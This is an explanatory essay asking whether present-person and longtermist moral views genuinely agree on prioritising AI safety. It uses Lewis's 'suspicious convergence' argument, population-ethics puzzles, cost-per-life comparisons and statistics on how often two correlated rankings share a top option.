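# Do present-person and longtermist views really agree on AI safety? How to judge a suspicious convergence

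## The two moral views, the claim that they agree, and the warning about such agreement

Many people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence believe that reducing those risks should come before most other uses of money, labour and political effort. Some of them add that it hardly matters which of two moral views one starts from. On the present-person view, only the interests of people alive now count, while longtermism gives great weight to all the generations that could come later. One would not ordinarily expect such different views to support the same priority. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, warned against trusting such agreement too readily. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. Lewis was writing about other causes,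 but his warning fits the case for AI safety rather well.

### Who counts

Suppose a disaster kills everyone next year. On the present-person view, the loss is about eight billion lives. A longtermist also counts everyone who would have lived later.

That second group could be very large. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses estimates by Toby Newberry. In his smallest scenario, humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. With ten billion lives per century for ten thousand more centuries, that makes 100 trillion future lives, or more than twelve thousand for each person now alive. In his largest scenario, where digital minds spread across the galaxy, the number is 1 followed by 45 zeros. If future people count, the future far outweighs the present even in the smallest scenario.

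Longtermism comes in a weaker and a stronger form. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe it roughly as the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermists think it is *the* key moral priority. William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who developed longtermism, drew this distinction in a reply to Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He prefers to promote the weaker claim because he is more confident of it and because both claims mostly support the same actions at present. Greaves and MacAskill defend a more exact version of strong longtermism. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future (a hundred or more years away), and that most of its benefit falls there. A weak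 longtermist can still give most of her money to people who are poor now, but a strong longtermist could justify that only if it were also close to best for the far future.

The present-person view is the strictest of a family of person-affecting views, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Their defenders hold that we can improve the world by making people happy, but not by creating happy people. Unlike milder versions, the strict view gives no weight to people who do not exist yet. *How Important Is Population Ethics?* (Uehiro Centre, 2014) illustrates this with a choice between two policies that cost the same. Deworming pills would raise the quality of life of 100 million living people by a tenth, while a climate policy would do as much for 100 billion future people. On a strict person-affecting view, one should buy the pills, because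 the climate policy would change who meets whom and when, and so who comes to exist. The people who enjoy the better climate would never have lived without the policy.

Person-affecting views and the total view both have problems. Take a world whose only inhabitant, Juan, has a good life. If adding a new person is neither good nor bad, then adding Sherry with a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding her with a somewhat worse life. The two enlarged worlds must then be equally good. But the only difference between them is that Sherry is worse off in one, so that one is plainly worse. Defenders of person-affecting views can answer that the worlds with and without Sherry are not comparable in value, but this answer has its own difficulties. The total view adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so it implies that a vast population with lives barely worth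 living can be better than ten billion people with excellent ones. Philosophers have argued about these problems for decades. Much of the appeal of saying that both views support work on AI safety is that everyone else could get on with that work without waiting for the dispute to be settled.

The views do sometimes agree, but whether they do can depend only on the size of a risk. The Uehiro Centre post describes a choice, in a world of seven billion people, between saving 100 million of them from malaria for certain and removing a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. Ten per cent of seven billion is 700 million, so preventing the war is better even if only the living count. If the threat is instead a bioterrorist attack with a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll among the living falls to 70 million. On the present-person view, malaria then comes first, as it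 does for any extinction risk below about 1.4%. Anyone who also counts later generations would still choose to prevent extinction.

### What AI safety advocates want to put first

AI safety includes technical research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and to detect when they do not. Researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) focused on technical solutions when asked what should be done. The disaster they described most often was a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, although some worried more about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. AI safety also includes regulation, which might require companies to let outsiders test a powerful model before release. Other advocates want to slow development with a pause or a cap on computing power, to give researchers and governments more time.

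Research uses money and skilled people, while a slowdown also delays whatever good AI would have done. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, wants AI to arrive sooner, largely because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. So someone who reasons from the interests of living people can end up opposing a slowdown.

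An AI safety priority is a claim that some work or policy to reduce catastrophic risk from AI should come before other uses of the same resources. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published in February 2026 by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a broad claim of this kind. It says that the challenges of advanced AI are "the most pressing problems facing humanity today", and that only a few thousand people are focused on the most important of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for AI risk are weaker than many longtermists suppose, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes.

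The catastrophes in question are existential ones, meaning events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, with or without extinction. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a nuclear war that might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, and a totalitarian regime that could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

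The two views disagree about how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, one nuclear war kills 99.9% of humanity and another kills everybody. With eight billion people alive, the first war leaves eight million survivors. On the present-person view the two wars are nearly as bad as each other, but for a longtermist the second is vastly worse, since the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for thousands of centuries.

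Or suppose that nobody dies. AI systems follow their instructions and the living prosper, but the systems also fix poor values in place for all later generations. MacAskill thinks that a large share of the future's expected value could be lost in this way, but a strict present-person view gives little reason to object. Elliott Thornley, in *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, writes that giving a superintelligent AI the right values matters "on all plausible moral views", because it lowers the chance of a future full of bad lives. This is persuasive for anyone who thinks it bad to create miserable people, as many defenders of person-affecting views do, but not for someone who counts only people alive now, unless the misery begins within those people's lifetimes.

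Longtermists have lately focused more on dangers other than extinction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, finds solid reasons for moving some effort from AI takeover to the danger that a few people use AI to gain extreme power, though she is unsure that the two risks are similar in size. Such a power grab could hurt people alive today, but how its harm is divided between them and people centuries later is a separate question from how many people alive today an extinction would kill.

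### Oliver, Eleanor and the opera

Lewis opens his essay with an invented conversation. Oliver has concluded that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she is mainly interested in improving human welfare. Oliver replies that giving to the opera is also the best way to improve human welfare.

This seems odd even to someone who knows nothing about opera budgets. Oliver was looking for the best way to help the arts, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were also the best way to help people in general, ahead of every clinic and vaccine. It is more likely that Oliver loves opera and found the reasons afterwards. That would be motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach or keep a conclusion.

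Lewis argues that what is best for one aim is usually not best for another, so a claim that one option is best for both should make us suspect bias. He supports this with simple statistics about how the top scorers on two related measures tend to differ. His rule applies only to claims that an option is best. Something that does very well by one standard will often do fairly well by another, and he doesn't object to people who say only that. For example, he can believe that a vegan diet is best for animals, generally better for the environment and for health, and worse for taste, but he finds it much harder to believe that it is best for all four. Suspicion doesn't settle the matter, since Oliver might be biased and still be right.

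Lewis had people in his own movement in mind. Some supporters of global poverty charities had come to accept that the far future matters overwhelmingly, and had then concluded that poverty charities were also the best way to improve it. Supporters of animal charities had done the same with theirs. Both groups pointed to good effects on later generations, and both said that direct attempts to help those generations were too speculative. Lewis objected that they tended to stop there. A poverty charity's effect on the distant future is speculative too, and he had seen nobody show that it was less so. He also mentioned enthusiasts for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and people who discovered effective altruism and then concluded that their existing career was the best one. He admitted that he had made the same sort of argument for global poverty himself.

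Greaves and MacAskill later used the phrase against the same idea. They allowed that distributing malaria bednets might be the best way to improve the far future, but thought it unlikely, and wrote in a footnote that it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence".

Lewis conceded that he could not come up with good examples of the mistake among the far-future causes themselves. He said he might be biased, or there might be a selection effect, because these causes were so obscure that mostly well-informed people came across them. In that case, their supporters would have made the mistake more often if the causes had been better known. Newspapers and parliaments now discuss AI risk, so any protection obscurity once gave is much weaker today.

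### The warning turned on AI safety

The essay also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to start, and a commenter there gave an example. The commenter said that the site existed partly because Yudkowsky wanted to convince people that nothing deserved resources more than research on safe AI, and that many arguments there seemed to reach this conclusion wherever they started. The commenter did not necessarily disagree with the conclusion, but called the pattern a suspicious convergence.

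The AI safety case swaps the present and the future. Someone takes up AI safety for the sake of the future generations that an AI catastrophe would prevent from existing. When she meets a listener who doesn't think that merely possible people count, she says that AI safety is also the best cause for people alive today. Like the poverty advocates, she had already chosen her cause, and she still ranks it first when she judges it by a new standard.

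The claim that the two views agree has had prominent supporters. Alexander told readers under about fifty that unaligned AI might kill them and everyone they know, and thought that longtermism "pretty rarely" leads to different conclusions from a thoughtful concern for the short term. He relied on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave even odds of transformative AI by 2052. A few months later, the journalist Matthew Yglesias reported in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that she had moved her median date up to 2040. He argued that trying to avert a likely extinction in the near term is not philosophically controversial, and that the real dispute is over whether it is likely. But when MacAskill was asked whether the two camps agree on what is best to do, he answered "maybe" and added that he personally did not think so. He called any such agreement fragile,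 because more money or new evidence could easily end it.

There is a good explanation for the agreement and a less flattering one. It may reflect real robustness, meaning that the conclusion holds under several different assumptions. Nothing much ties the arts to human welfare in Oliver's case. An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would both kill the living and cut off everyone after them, so anything that prevented it would score well on both views for a single reason, a common cause. In that case the coincidence is not much of a coincidence. (It is also less reassuring than it sounds, since a person who has misjudged the danger will be wrong on both views together.)

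The other explanation is that the agreement is convenient for advocates. Most people are not longtermists, and *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* (2024) recommends near-term arguments for AI safety for that reason. An advocate who needs such an argument to succeed has a motive not to check it too closely.

Both explanations can be true. Alexander believed that the two views seldom disagree in practice, and he also preferred to talk about existential risk with non-philosophers because they then have to accept fewer controversial assumptions. He may have been right on both counts. An argument's persuasiveness is no evidence against it, but it helps explain why so many people repeat the argument without doing the calculations.

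## Stating what the views are said to agree on

Those calculations are useful only if it is clear what they should show, and people who say that the two views agree about AI safety can mean at least four things. Take a grant of $10 million to a team that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. From the weakest claim to the strongest, someone might say that on both views:

- the grant does some good;
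- it does enough good to deserve funding;
- no other use of the $10 million would do more good;
- it is the best use of the money, and the right total to spend on such work is also the same.

We would expect the views to agree that the grant does some good. If the tests make a lethal disaster less likely, they help both the people who might have died in it and those who would have lived afterwards. A vaccine programme or a decent school could also help both present and future people.

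Whether the grant deserves funding depends on what cost per life saved one will accept, and that threshold varies enormously. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation values saving one life at about $11.8 million. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with malaria bednets at around $4,000. A safety project that saved one living person for every $5 million would easily meet the department's threshold, but bednets would save more than a thousand times as many people for the same money. So a government and a charitable donor could reach opposite decisions about the project even if both counted only people alive now.

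Anyone who says that AI safety is the best use of the money on both views has to compare it with every serious rival once on each view, because only one option can come first (ties aside). Lewis warned about this sort of claim.

It is even harder for the two views to agree on how much to spend in total. Alexander, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 living people's lives, and that good global health charities could save that many for $30 million. Counting the 100 trillion future lives in Newberry's smallest scenario adds another 100 million lives to the value of that chance, which at Alexander's price per life comes to more than $400 billion. Two people could therefore both put AI safety first today, but the one who counts only present people would want to stop spending long before the other.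 They would settle on the same total only if something else stopped them both, such as a lack of useful projects.

### What advocates have claimed

Many of the best-known statements are weaker than they sound. *Does the importance of AI risk depend on caring about the long-term future?*, an explanatory page for newcomers, answers no, because AI could cause a worldwide disaster within the lifetimes of most people now alive. That claim is about how serious the problem is. It doesn't follow that any particular grant does good, since a problem can be very serious even if nobody knows how to reduce it.

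In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a letter that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They were asking for serious attention and resources, but they didn't rank AI above pandemics, nuclear war or malaria. MacAskill has similarly said that a sane world would do far more to prevent global catastrophes in general, even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

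Shulman and Thornley make the most careful case that such work deserves funding. They argue that "many interventions available to governments pass a cost-benefit analysis test", and that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would be worth its cost even counting only the benefits to Americans alive today. The package includes research on making AI systems do what people intend. They don't say that the package is the best use of the money.

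Shulman and Thornley also make the bolder claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would cut existential risk "by almost as much as" a strongly longtermist one. But they expect the longtermist government to spend far more. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies, or build sealed colonies far underground whose residents train to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. If the two governments end up with nearly the same level of risk, most of that extra money must buy very little safety. Some longtermists would object to the comparison, because they care a great deal about future people but think there are limits to what governments may demand of people alive now. Even so, Shulman and Thornley expect longtermists to keep wanting "pure longtermist goods", such as refuges, which do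 little for anyone alive now.

*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, states that risks from advanced AI "rank highest among the world's most pressing problems". 80,000 Hours began with global poverty, moved on to factory farming because of the number of animals involved, and then turned to future generations, who could outnumber everyone alive today many times over. Finally, it looked for the largest and most neglected existential risks, and settled on AI. The ranking therefore depends heavily on concern for future people. About agreement, the guide says only that some actions "help both people living now and future generations". It does not say that AI ranks first on both views, though a hurried reader could easily infer this from the two statements together.

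Alexander went further than any of these. He thought that longtermism and "thoughtful short-termism" seldom lead to different conclusions, and that when they do, the differences "rarely affect real practice". This is close to saying the two views produce the same ranking. He allowed for some exceptions. A longtermist might fund research that raises economic growth by a hundredth of a percentage point a year, because the gains compound over centuries, or slow efforts to improve people's values. But he saw few longtermists doing either, because most expected AI to end or transform civilisation within a century and so focused on the same decades as everyone else.

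Alexander also made up a case where the views disagree, much like the Uehiro Centre's choice between malaria and bioterrorism. One option saves a billion people from poverty for certain, and the other removes a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought real choices almost never look like this, because nobody can rescue a billion people with certainty. He made a similar point about his own $30 million example, saying that anyone with that much money could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

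The argument depends mostly on that last step, and he offered no evidence for it. It may well be right, but it is a guess about how much safety work achieves, and someone who guessed lower would find that the views disagree quite often. His thoughtful short-termist also plans for the next hundred years and so cares about children who will be born in 2060, whom the strict present-person view does not count. Even if Alexander is right about his short-termist, his conclusion may not hold for the strict present-person view.

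MacAskill made a remark that is easy to misread, that strong longtermism mostly leads to the same choices at today's level of spending. He was comparing strong longtermism with the weaker form, and he doubted that longtermists agree with people who focus on the near term.

### Causes, projects and budgets

Showing that the views agree on AI safety as a cause does not show that they agree on what anyone should do. Agreement on actions can depend on who is deciding. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a post that mostly supports the claim that the views agree, gives the example of a programmer choosing a career. As a longtermist she might go into AI safety research, but as a neartermist she might do better to earn a high salary and donate much of it. For a policymaker, improving the institutions within reach could be the best option on both views.

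Whether the views agree can also depend on the policy. Two people may both want more research on AI safety but disagree about a pause. A set of policies can also be worth its cost even if some of the policies in it are not. Shulman and Thornley find that their whole set of measures is worth the cost, but a particular AI project within it could still be a waste of money on one view or both.

Barnett argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, it would be an absolute disaster for everyone alive, but a "localized, short-term disaster" because the AI systems could carry on a civilisation of their own. A longtermist who thinks the AI systems' lives would be as valuable as ours therefore loses much of the usual reason to treat a takeover as astronomically bad. On the present-person view, it is exactly as bad as before. Plenty of longtermists would reply that such a civilisation might contain nothing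 of value, but the example shows that longtermism does not automatically support every AI safety priority more strongly than the present-person view does.

Whether the two views agree can also depend on how much has already been spent. In the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a 2022 post, one participant found it plausible but not obvious that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk is very cost-effective, since AI safety was such a young field that there might be no easy wins. Even if the claim is true, it concerns the first billion, and a donor today is deciding about the next one. If the best projects are funded first, each further billion achieves less, and at some point the present-person view will favour bednets while longtermism still favours AI safety.

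Longtermists disagree about how long they would want to keep increasing spending. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two positions. Minimal longtermism holds that there are a few excellent ways to help the far future, which are excellent partly because so little has been invested in them. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many ways to help, and that they would remain highly valuable even after massive investment. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. If the expansive position is right, agreement at today's level of spending is very little evidence of what the two views would recommend after a large increase.

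### The convergence thesis

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses the name "convergence thesis" for a much more general idea, that the best option in the short term will often be "near-best" in the long term too. He suggests this might mean achieving at least 90% of the largest far-future benefit available. His example is promoting economic growth, which some people think is the best way to secure a good future. It is also among the best things one can do for people now.

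If the thesis held everywhere, strong longtermism would come out true rather cheaply. Where the best short-term options are already close to best for the far future, as Greaves and MacAskill's definition requires, a person could choose by looking only at the next few decades and would seldom go wrong. The convergence post makes this point in a footnote: strong longtermism would be "trivially true" and perhaps not much use for making decisions. (Greaves and MacAskill also require that most of the benefit falls in the far future, and convergence alone would not guarantee that.)

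Greaves and MacAskill do not accept the thesis. They think one can find the best options by looking at far-future effects first, and they believe, but do not argue, that the same is not true of near-future effects. They also expect that if society adopted their view, "much of what we prioritise in the world today would change". They would have little reason to expect this if short-term thinking already led to nearly the same choices.

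Thorstad is sceptical too, observing that most of the examples longtermists use are not close to best in the short term, though he notes that Shulman and Thornley might disagree. One of his own cases, the Space Guard Survey, shows how wide the gap can be. For $70 million, the survey has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Thorstad supposes that one of these hits the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, and that an unforeseen impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Even if the survey removed that danger for a century, it would save only about one living person on average, whereas $70 million spent on bednets would save about 17,500 people now. If the future holds 10<sup>18</sup> lives, Newberry's figure for a humanity that stays on Earth but includes digital minds, the survey would save more than 160 million of them on average.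 This calculation is unfair to the survey because it leaves out impacts that kill many people without causing extinction, but a present-person case for asteroid tracking would have to rest on those smaller disasters.

The thesis also supports the wrong inference for AI safety, from what is best in the short term to what is good in the long term. The poverty charities' supporters made the same inference. Someone could therefore accept the whole thesis and still think that people alive today would gain more from bednets than from AI safety work.

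### Ord's five foundations

Ord makes the broadest version of the claim in *The precipice*, where he argues that concern about existential risk can rest on five separate foundations. One is the present, because a catastrophe could kill everyone now alive. Another is the future, because of all the lives and achievements a catastrophe would prevent. Ord says the future is what really motivates him.

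The remaining three arguments do not depend on counting lives. The argument from the past is that people inherited a world built up by some ten thousand generations and owe it to those generations to pass that world on. In the argument from civilisational virtue, humanity's behaviour is judged as if it were a single person's. Ord finds humanity "crazily impatient and imprudent" and compares it to an adolescent a fifth of the way through life who plans about eight hours ahead, roughly the equivalent of a couple of election cycles. The third argument is that humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe, in which case their extinction would have cosmic significance.

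These arguments do show that people with very different moral outlooks can want to reduce existential risk. On the scale above, this is mostly agreement that the work does some good, and perhaps that it deserves more money than it gets. Nobody can work out from a debt to their ancestors whether $10 million should go to AI safety or to malaria. And a person who counts only the interests of people alive now can use just one of the five arguments, so the other four don't strengthen her case for AI safety.

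The five can also support different projects. A refuge might keep 10,000 people alive through a disaster that kills everyone else. If their descendants rebuild, the refuge will have preserved humanity's future, kept the chain of generations going and perhaps saved the only intelligent life there is. But it will have saved only about one in every 800,000 people alive today.

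## Estimating how surprising agreement would be

If AI safety is the best use of $10 million on both views, it ranks first by two different standards. Lewis suggests picturing the two rankings as a scatterplot, where each dot is an option, such as a charity or a research project. Dots further right do better by one standard, and dots higher up do better by the other.

If the standards are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud, and knowing which dot is furthest right doesn't help you guess which is highest. Lewis calls this no convergence. Under strong convergence, the dots lie on a straight line, and the same dot is always both furthest right and highest. Most pairs of standards show weak convergence, where the dots form a slanted ellipse. For example, people who run fast can usually throw fairly far too. Lewis thinks charitable causes are related this way, since what helps the global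 poor is generally good for the far future as well.

An ellipse is rounded at the end, so the dot furthest to the right is usually not the highest one. Trade-offs partly explain this. In the general population, good runners tend to be good throwers, but an Olympic sprinter and an Olympic javelin thrower have each trained for one skill at the expense of the other. Charitable projects specialise too, and a sealed underground refuge is an extreme example.

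Even without trade-offs between two measures, chance usually makes the top scorer on one different from the top scorer on the other. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, supposes that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally and are independent of each other. Smarter people are then richer on average, but the smartest person is probably not the richest. Say she is four standard deviations above average in intelligence, as about one person in 30,000 is. Her conscientiousness is most likely near the average, so her total is about four. People at least three standard deviations above average in intelligence are more than forty times as common. A few of them are also at least two above average in conscientiousness, which gives them a total of at least five.

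### The odds of a shared winner

The chance that the same option ranks first under both standards depends on the number of options, *n*, and the correlation between the standards, *r*, which runs from 0 for unrelated standards to 1 for standards that rank the options identically. If the standards are unrelated, the winner of the first ranking is as likely as any other option to win the second, so the chance is 1/*n*.

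For correlated standards, the usual assumption is that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With only two options, the same one wins twice if the gap between their scores has the same sign on both standards. The two gaps also have correlation *r*, and the chance that they share a sign is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. That comes to 67% when *r* is 0.5 and 80% when it is 0.8.

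With more options, suppose that one of them scores *x* on the first standard and *y* on the second. It wins both rankings if each of the other *n* − 1 options scores below *x* on the first and below *y* on the second. Adding up over all possible scores, and over the *n* options that could be the winner, gives

*n* ∬ φ(*x*, *y*) Φ(*x*, *y*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x* d*y*

where φ is the probability density of a pair of scores with correlation *r*, and Φ is the chance that another option falls below both. Computer scientists have a use for the same integral. In *Provable Classical and Quantum Local Algorithms for Max-k-Cut and Quantum Advantage* (2026) it gives the chance that two linked points in a network end up in the same group. *Hermite Brings a Laptop* (2026) credits Frieze and Jerrum with showing that this chance is a power series in *r* whose coefficients are never negative and add up to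 one. So for positive correlations it rises steadily with *r*, and it reaches certainty only when *r* is 1.

The table gives the chance of a shared winner. Its figures for correlated standards with 10 or 100 options are approximate and are consistent with simulations by the pseudonymous writer Gwern in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

| Number of options | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
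|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 29% | 52% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 11% | 32% |

For any correlation below 1, the chance that both views rank the same option first falls towards zero as the number of options grows. Gwern finds that a 50% chance requires a correlation of about 0.78 with 10 options and 0.91 with 100. Those are high correlations to expect between two moral views. For comparison, Gwern puts the correlation between two sittings of the SAT, an American college admissions test, at about 0.95.

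As the number of options grows, the chance that two correlated standards pick the same winner falls more slowly than it would for unrelated standards. With a correlation of 0.5, correlated standards are only a third more likely than unrelated ones to share a winner when there are two options, but about eleven times as likely when there are a hundred.

Coming first on one standard is therefore still evidence that an option does well on the other. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, worked out how likely an option with a given rank on one standard is to have each possible rank on the other. Lucas (1979), in *Ordering of Concomitants of Order Statistics, with Applications*, looked at their results for nine options and correlations from 0.1 to 0.95. At every correlation, the top option on one standard was more likely to rank first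 on the other than to have any other single rank. Lewis says much the same about the opera. If Eleanor knew only that the opera is best for the arts, it would also be her best guess for what is best for human welfare, but that guess would very probably be wrong.

The table is hard to apply to AI safety because nobody has measured the correlation between what the present-person view and longtermism recommend. The number of options also depends on how finely one divides them. If AI safety is one of ten broad causes and the correlation is 0.5, the two views have a 29% chance of ranking the same cause first, so agreement would not be very surprising. The chance is much lower if the claim is about one research project out of hundreds. Agreement about causes is therefore much less suspicious than agreement about projects.

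Gwern also warns against caring too much about who comes first, because the best all-round candidate may not come first on any single measure. A donor torn between the two views might do better with a project that comes third on both than with one that comes first on one and does badly on the other.

Lewis adds that a shared winner is more likely when the scores have heavy tails, meaning that a few options do enormously better than the rest. This holds only if whatever makes an option extreme by one standard also makes it extreme by the other. Winning depends on the order of the scores, so stretching one scale until its top scores are enormous doesn't change which option wins, as Lucas points out for ranks in general.

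A blog post, *Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart*, illustrates this with Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was a champion bodybuilder, a film star, a state governor and a property millionaire. Its author supposes that the world has eight billion people and about 100,000 places at the top across all fields. If the places were filled independently, the expected number of people holding four would be about a hundred-billionth. The author counts four or five such people, including Benjamin Franklin. The calculation is deliberately crude, and it is easy to find four fields for someone once you know what he did. But Schwarzenegger's successes plainly weren't independent. Bodybuilding made him famous and got him film roles, and the films helped to make him governor. The author concludes that for the winners to coincide, something has to connect the fields, either a common cause or success in one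 that leads to success in another, and that heavy tails alone are not enough.

### One cause, two verdicts

A commenter on Lewis's essay offered a common cause for one of Lewis's examples. Animals did not evolve to be food. They use much of the energy they eat to move and think instead of to grow edible flesh, so farming them takes more land and water than growing plants, and they suffer in the process. This makes a vegan diet good for both animals and the environment, so the agreement between those two goals is not a coincidence. The explanation does not support the claim that vegan food also tastes best.

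AI safety may have a common cause of the same kind. Suppose that a project's only effect is to lower the probability of human extinction in the near future by *d*. If *N* people are alive now, the project saves *d* × *N* lives on average on the present-person view. If *F* more people would live later, it saves *d* × (*N* + *F*) lives on the longtermist view. With eight billion people alive and the 100 trillion future lives in Newberry's smallest scenario, the longtermist score is always about 12,500 times the present-person score. All such projects therefore lie on a straight line through the scatterplot, and the two views must rank them in the same order.

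Suppose two projects cost $10 million each. One lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten million, and the other lowers it by five in ten million. On average, the first saves 800 living people and the second saves 4,000. If future generations count, the figures are about 10 million and 50 million. The second project saves more people either way, so it is better on both views.

But this only ranks extinction projects against each other. At $4,000 a life, $10 million spent on bednets saves 2,500 people. On the present-person view, bednets rank between the two projects. On the longtermist view they rank last, unless saving those 2,500 people also does a great deal for later generations. An extinction project that beats bednets for people alive today will beat them by even more once future people count, but a project that beats bednets on the longtermist view may do so only because of future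 people.

If AI safety comes first for people alive today because it prevents extinction, it is no surprise that it comes first for longtermists too. Lewis's suspicion should then apply to the claim that it comes first for people alive today. That claim depends on the size of *d*, which we can't infer from the common cause.

### What breaks the proportion

Real projects do more than change the probability of extinction in the near future. Their scores look more like this:

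- on the present-person view, *d* × *s* × *N* + *b*;
- on the longtermist view, *d* × (*N* + *F*) + *b* + *v*.

Here *s* is the share of today's people who would still be alive when the disaster struck, *b* is the project's other effect on people alive now, counted in lives, and *v* is its effect on later generations apart from keeping humanity in existence. The two scores are guaranteed to rank projects in the same order only if *s* is the same for every project and both *b* and *v* are negligible.

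Other benefits to living people can easily reverse the ranking of two projects on the present-person view. For example, a security project might lower the risk of extinction by two in ten million and also prevent ordinary hospital computer failures that would have killed 3,000 people. It would save 4,600 living people on average, so on the present-person view it would beat the project that saves 4,000. A longtermist would still prefer the other project, because it would save about 50 million lives, compared with 20 million for the security project.

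Effects on the later future can do the same. Preventing AI systems from locking in poor values, the danger that worries MacAskill, would add an enormous *v* to a project's longtermist score and perhaps nothing to its present-person score. A longtermist might put such a project first even if it had no effect on extinction.

Timing matters because many people alive today will die of other causes before a later disaster. Suppose a third project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, but that risk falls in the 2080s, when perhaps a fifth of today's people will still be alive. On average it saves 1,600 of them, all old by then, with fewer years to lose. A longtermist would choose this project over the one that saves 4,000 people in the near future because it prevents twice as much extinction risk, but it does worse on the present-person view. If the disaster would come in 2150, the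 present-person view gives almost no reason to prevent it. For people who expect advanced AI within a few decades, AI risk fits the simple model better than most extinction risks do, but it fits much less well for people who don't.

Together, these points suggest a high correlation between how the two views rate projects within the part of AI safety that deals with near-term extinction, and a lower one across AI safety as a whole. That is a better reason to expect some agreement than any Oliver could have given for the opera. The two views may still favor different projects in some cases, since a modest side benefit can change which project comes first.

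### Ten weak arguments

*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* makes a broader case. It lists ten weak arguments that agreement between the two outlooks would not be surprising, without trying to show that they do agree. It uses "neartermism" for any view that is not longtermist, so the arguments cover more people than the strict present-person view does. The author admits that the exercise "does still feel a bit contrived" and expects that someone could write a similar list in favour of disagreement.

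One argument is that both outlooks care about things the world neglects. The author says that politicians seldom think past the next election, and that the British government's national risk register looked only two years ahead. People alive today have most of their remaining years beyond that period, so there should be neglected opportunities to help them, and longtermists look for opportunities in the same neglected years. A commenter called this a non sequitur, which seems right. If society neglects the next fifty years, the best ways to help living people may be unusual, but they needn't be the ones longtermists favour. The author's own example of short-sightedness is poor care for elderly people with mental illness. Improving that care could do a lot of good for people alive today but would probably do little for anyone in the year 3000.

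The argument from high risk estimates is better. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, or about one in 600 (0.17%) a year if the risk is spread evenly. The author compares this with a yearly chance of about 0.005% of dying of malaria and 0.003% of dying in a British traffic accident, and concludes that a global catastrophe is more than ten times as likely to kill you as any other major cause of death. That is an exaggeration, since cardiovascular disease kills nearly 20 million people a year, or about 0.24% of everyone alive. Another commenter pointed out that Ord's figure covers all existential catastrophes, including an unrecoverable collapse, and that some of those would leave many people alive. Still, even a tenth of Ord's figure would be more than three times the chance of dying of malaria.

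The main difficulty is that a large risk may be very hard to reduce. The commenter who objected to the non sequitur thought this argument fair at first sight, but doubted that anyone could prevent global catastrophes effectively enough to compete with malaria nets if only present lives count. Malaria kills far fewer people than Ord's figure would suggest for existential catastrophe, but a donor knows roughly what a net does. In the model above, the high estimate is the amount of risk there is to remove, and *d* is how much of it $10 million would remove, so someone could accept a risk of one in six and still think *d* is tiny.

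The author also argues that because the distribution of impact is heavy-tailed, with some ways of doing good vastly more powerful than others, the same very powerful tool may be best for both the short and the long term. One candidate is economic growth, which the economist Tyler Cowen recommends for the long-term future and Hauke Hillebrandt recommends for global development. Commenters replied that a tool can have large effects in both the short and the long term without both effects being good. Faster growth may speed up AI capabilities more than safety. Better decision-making tools help an institution pursue its existing aims, which may be bad. One commenter thought that, because almost all existential risk comes from human activity, we should start with roughly even odds that growth and scientific progress are good for the long run. If that is right, growth could be at the far right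 of the scatterplot and at either the very top or the very bottom. Such disagreements matter a great deal for AI because the same advance can cure diseases and bring a dangerous system closer.

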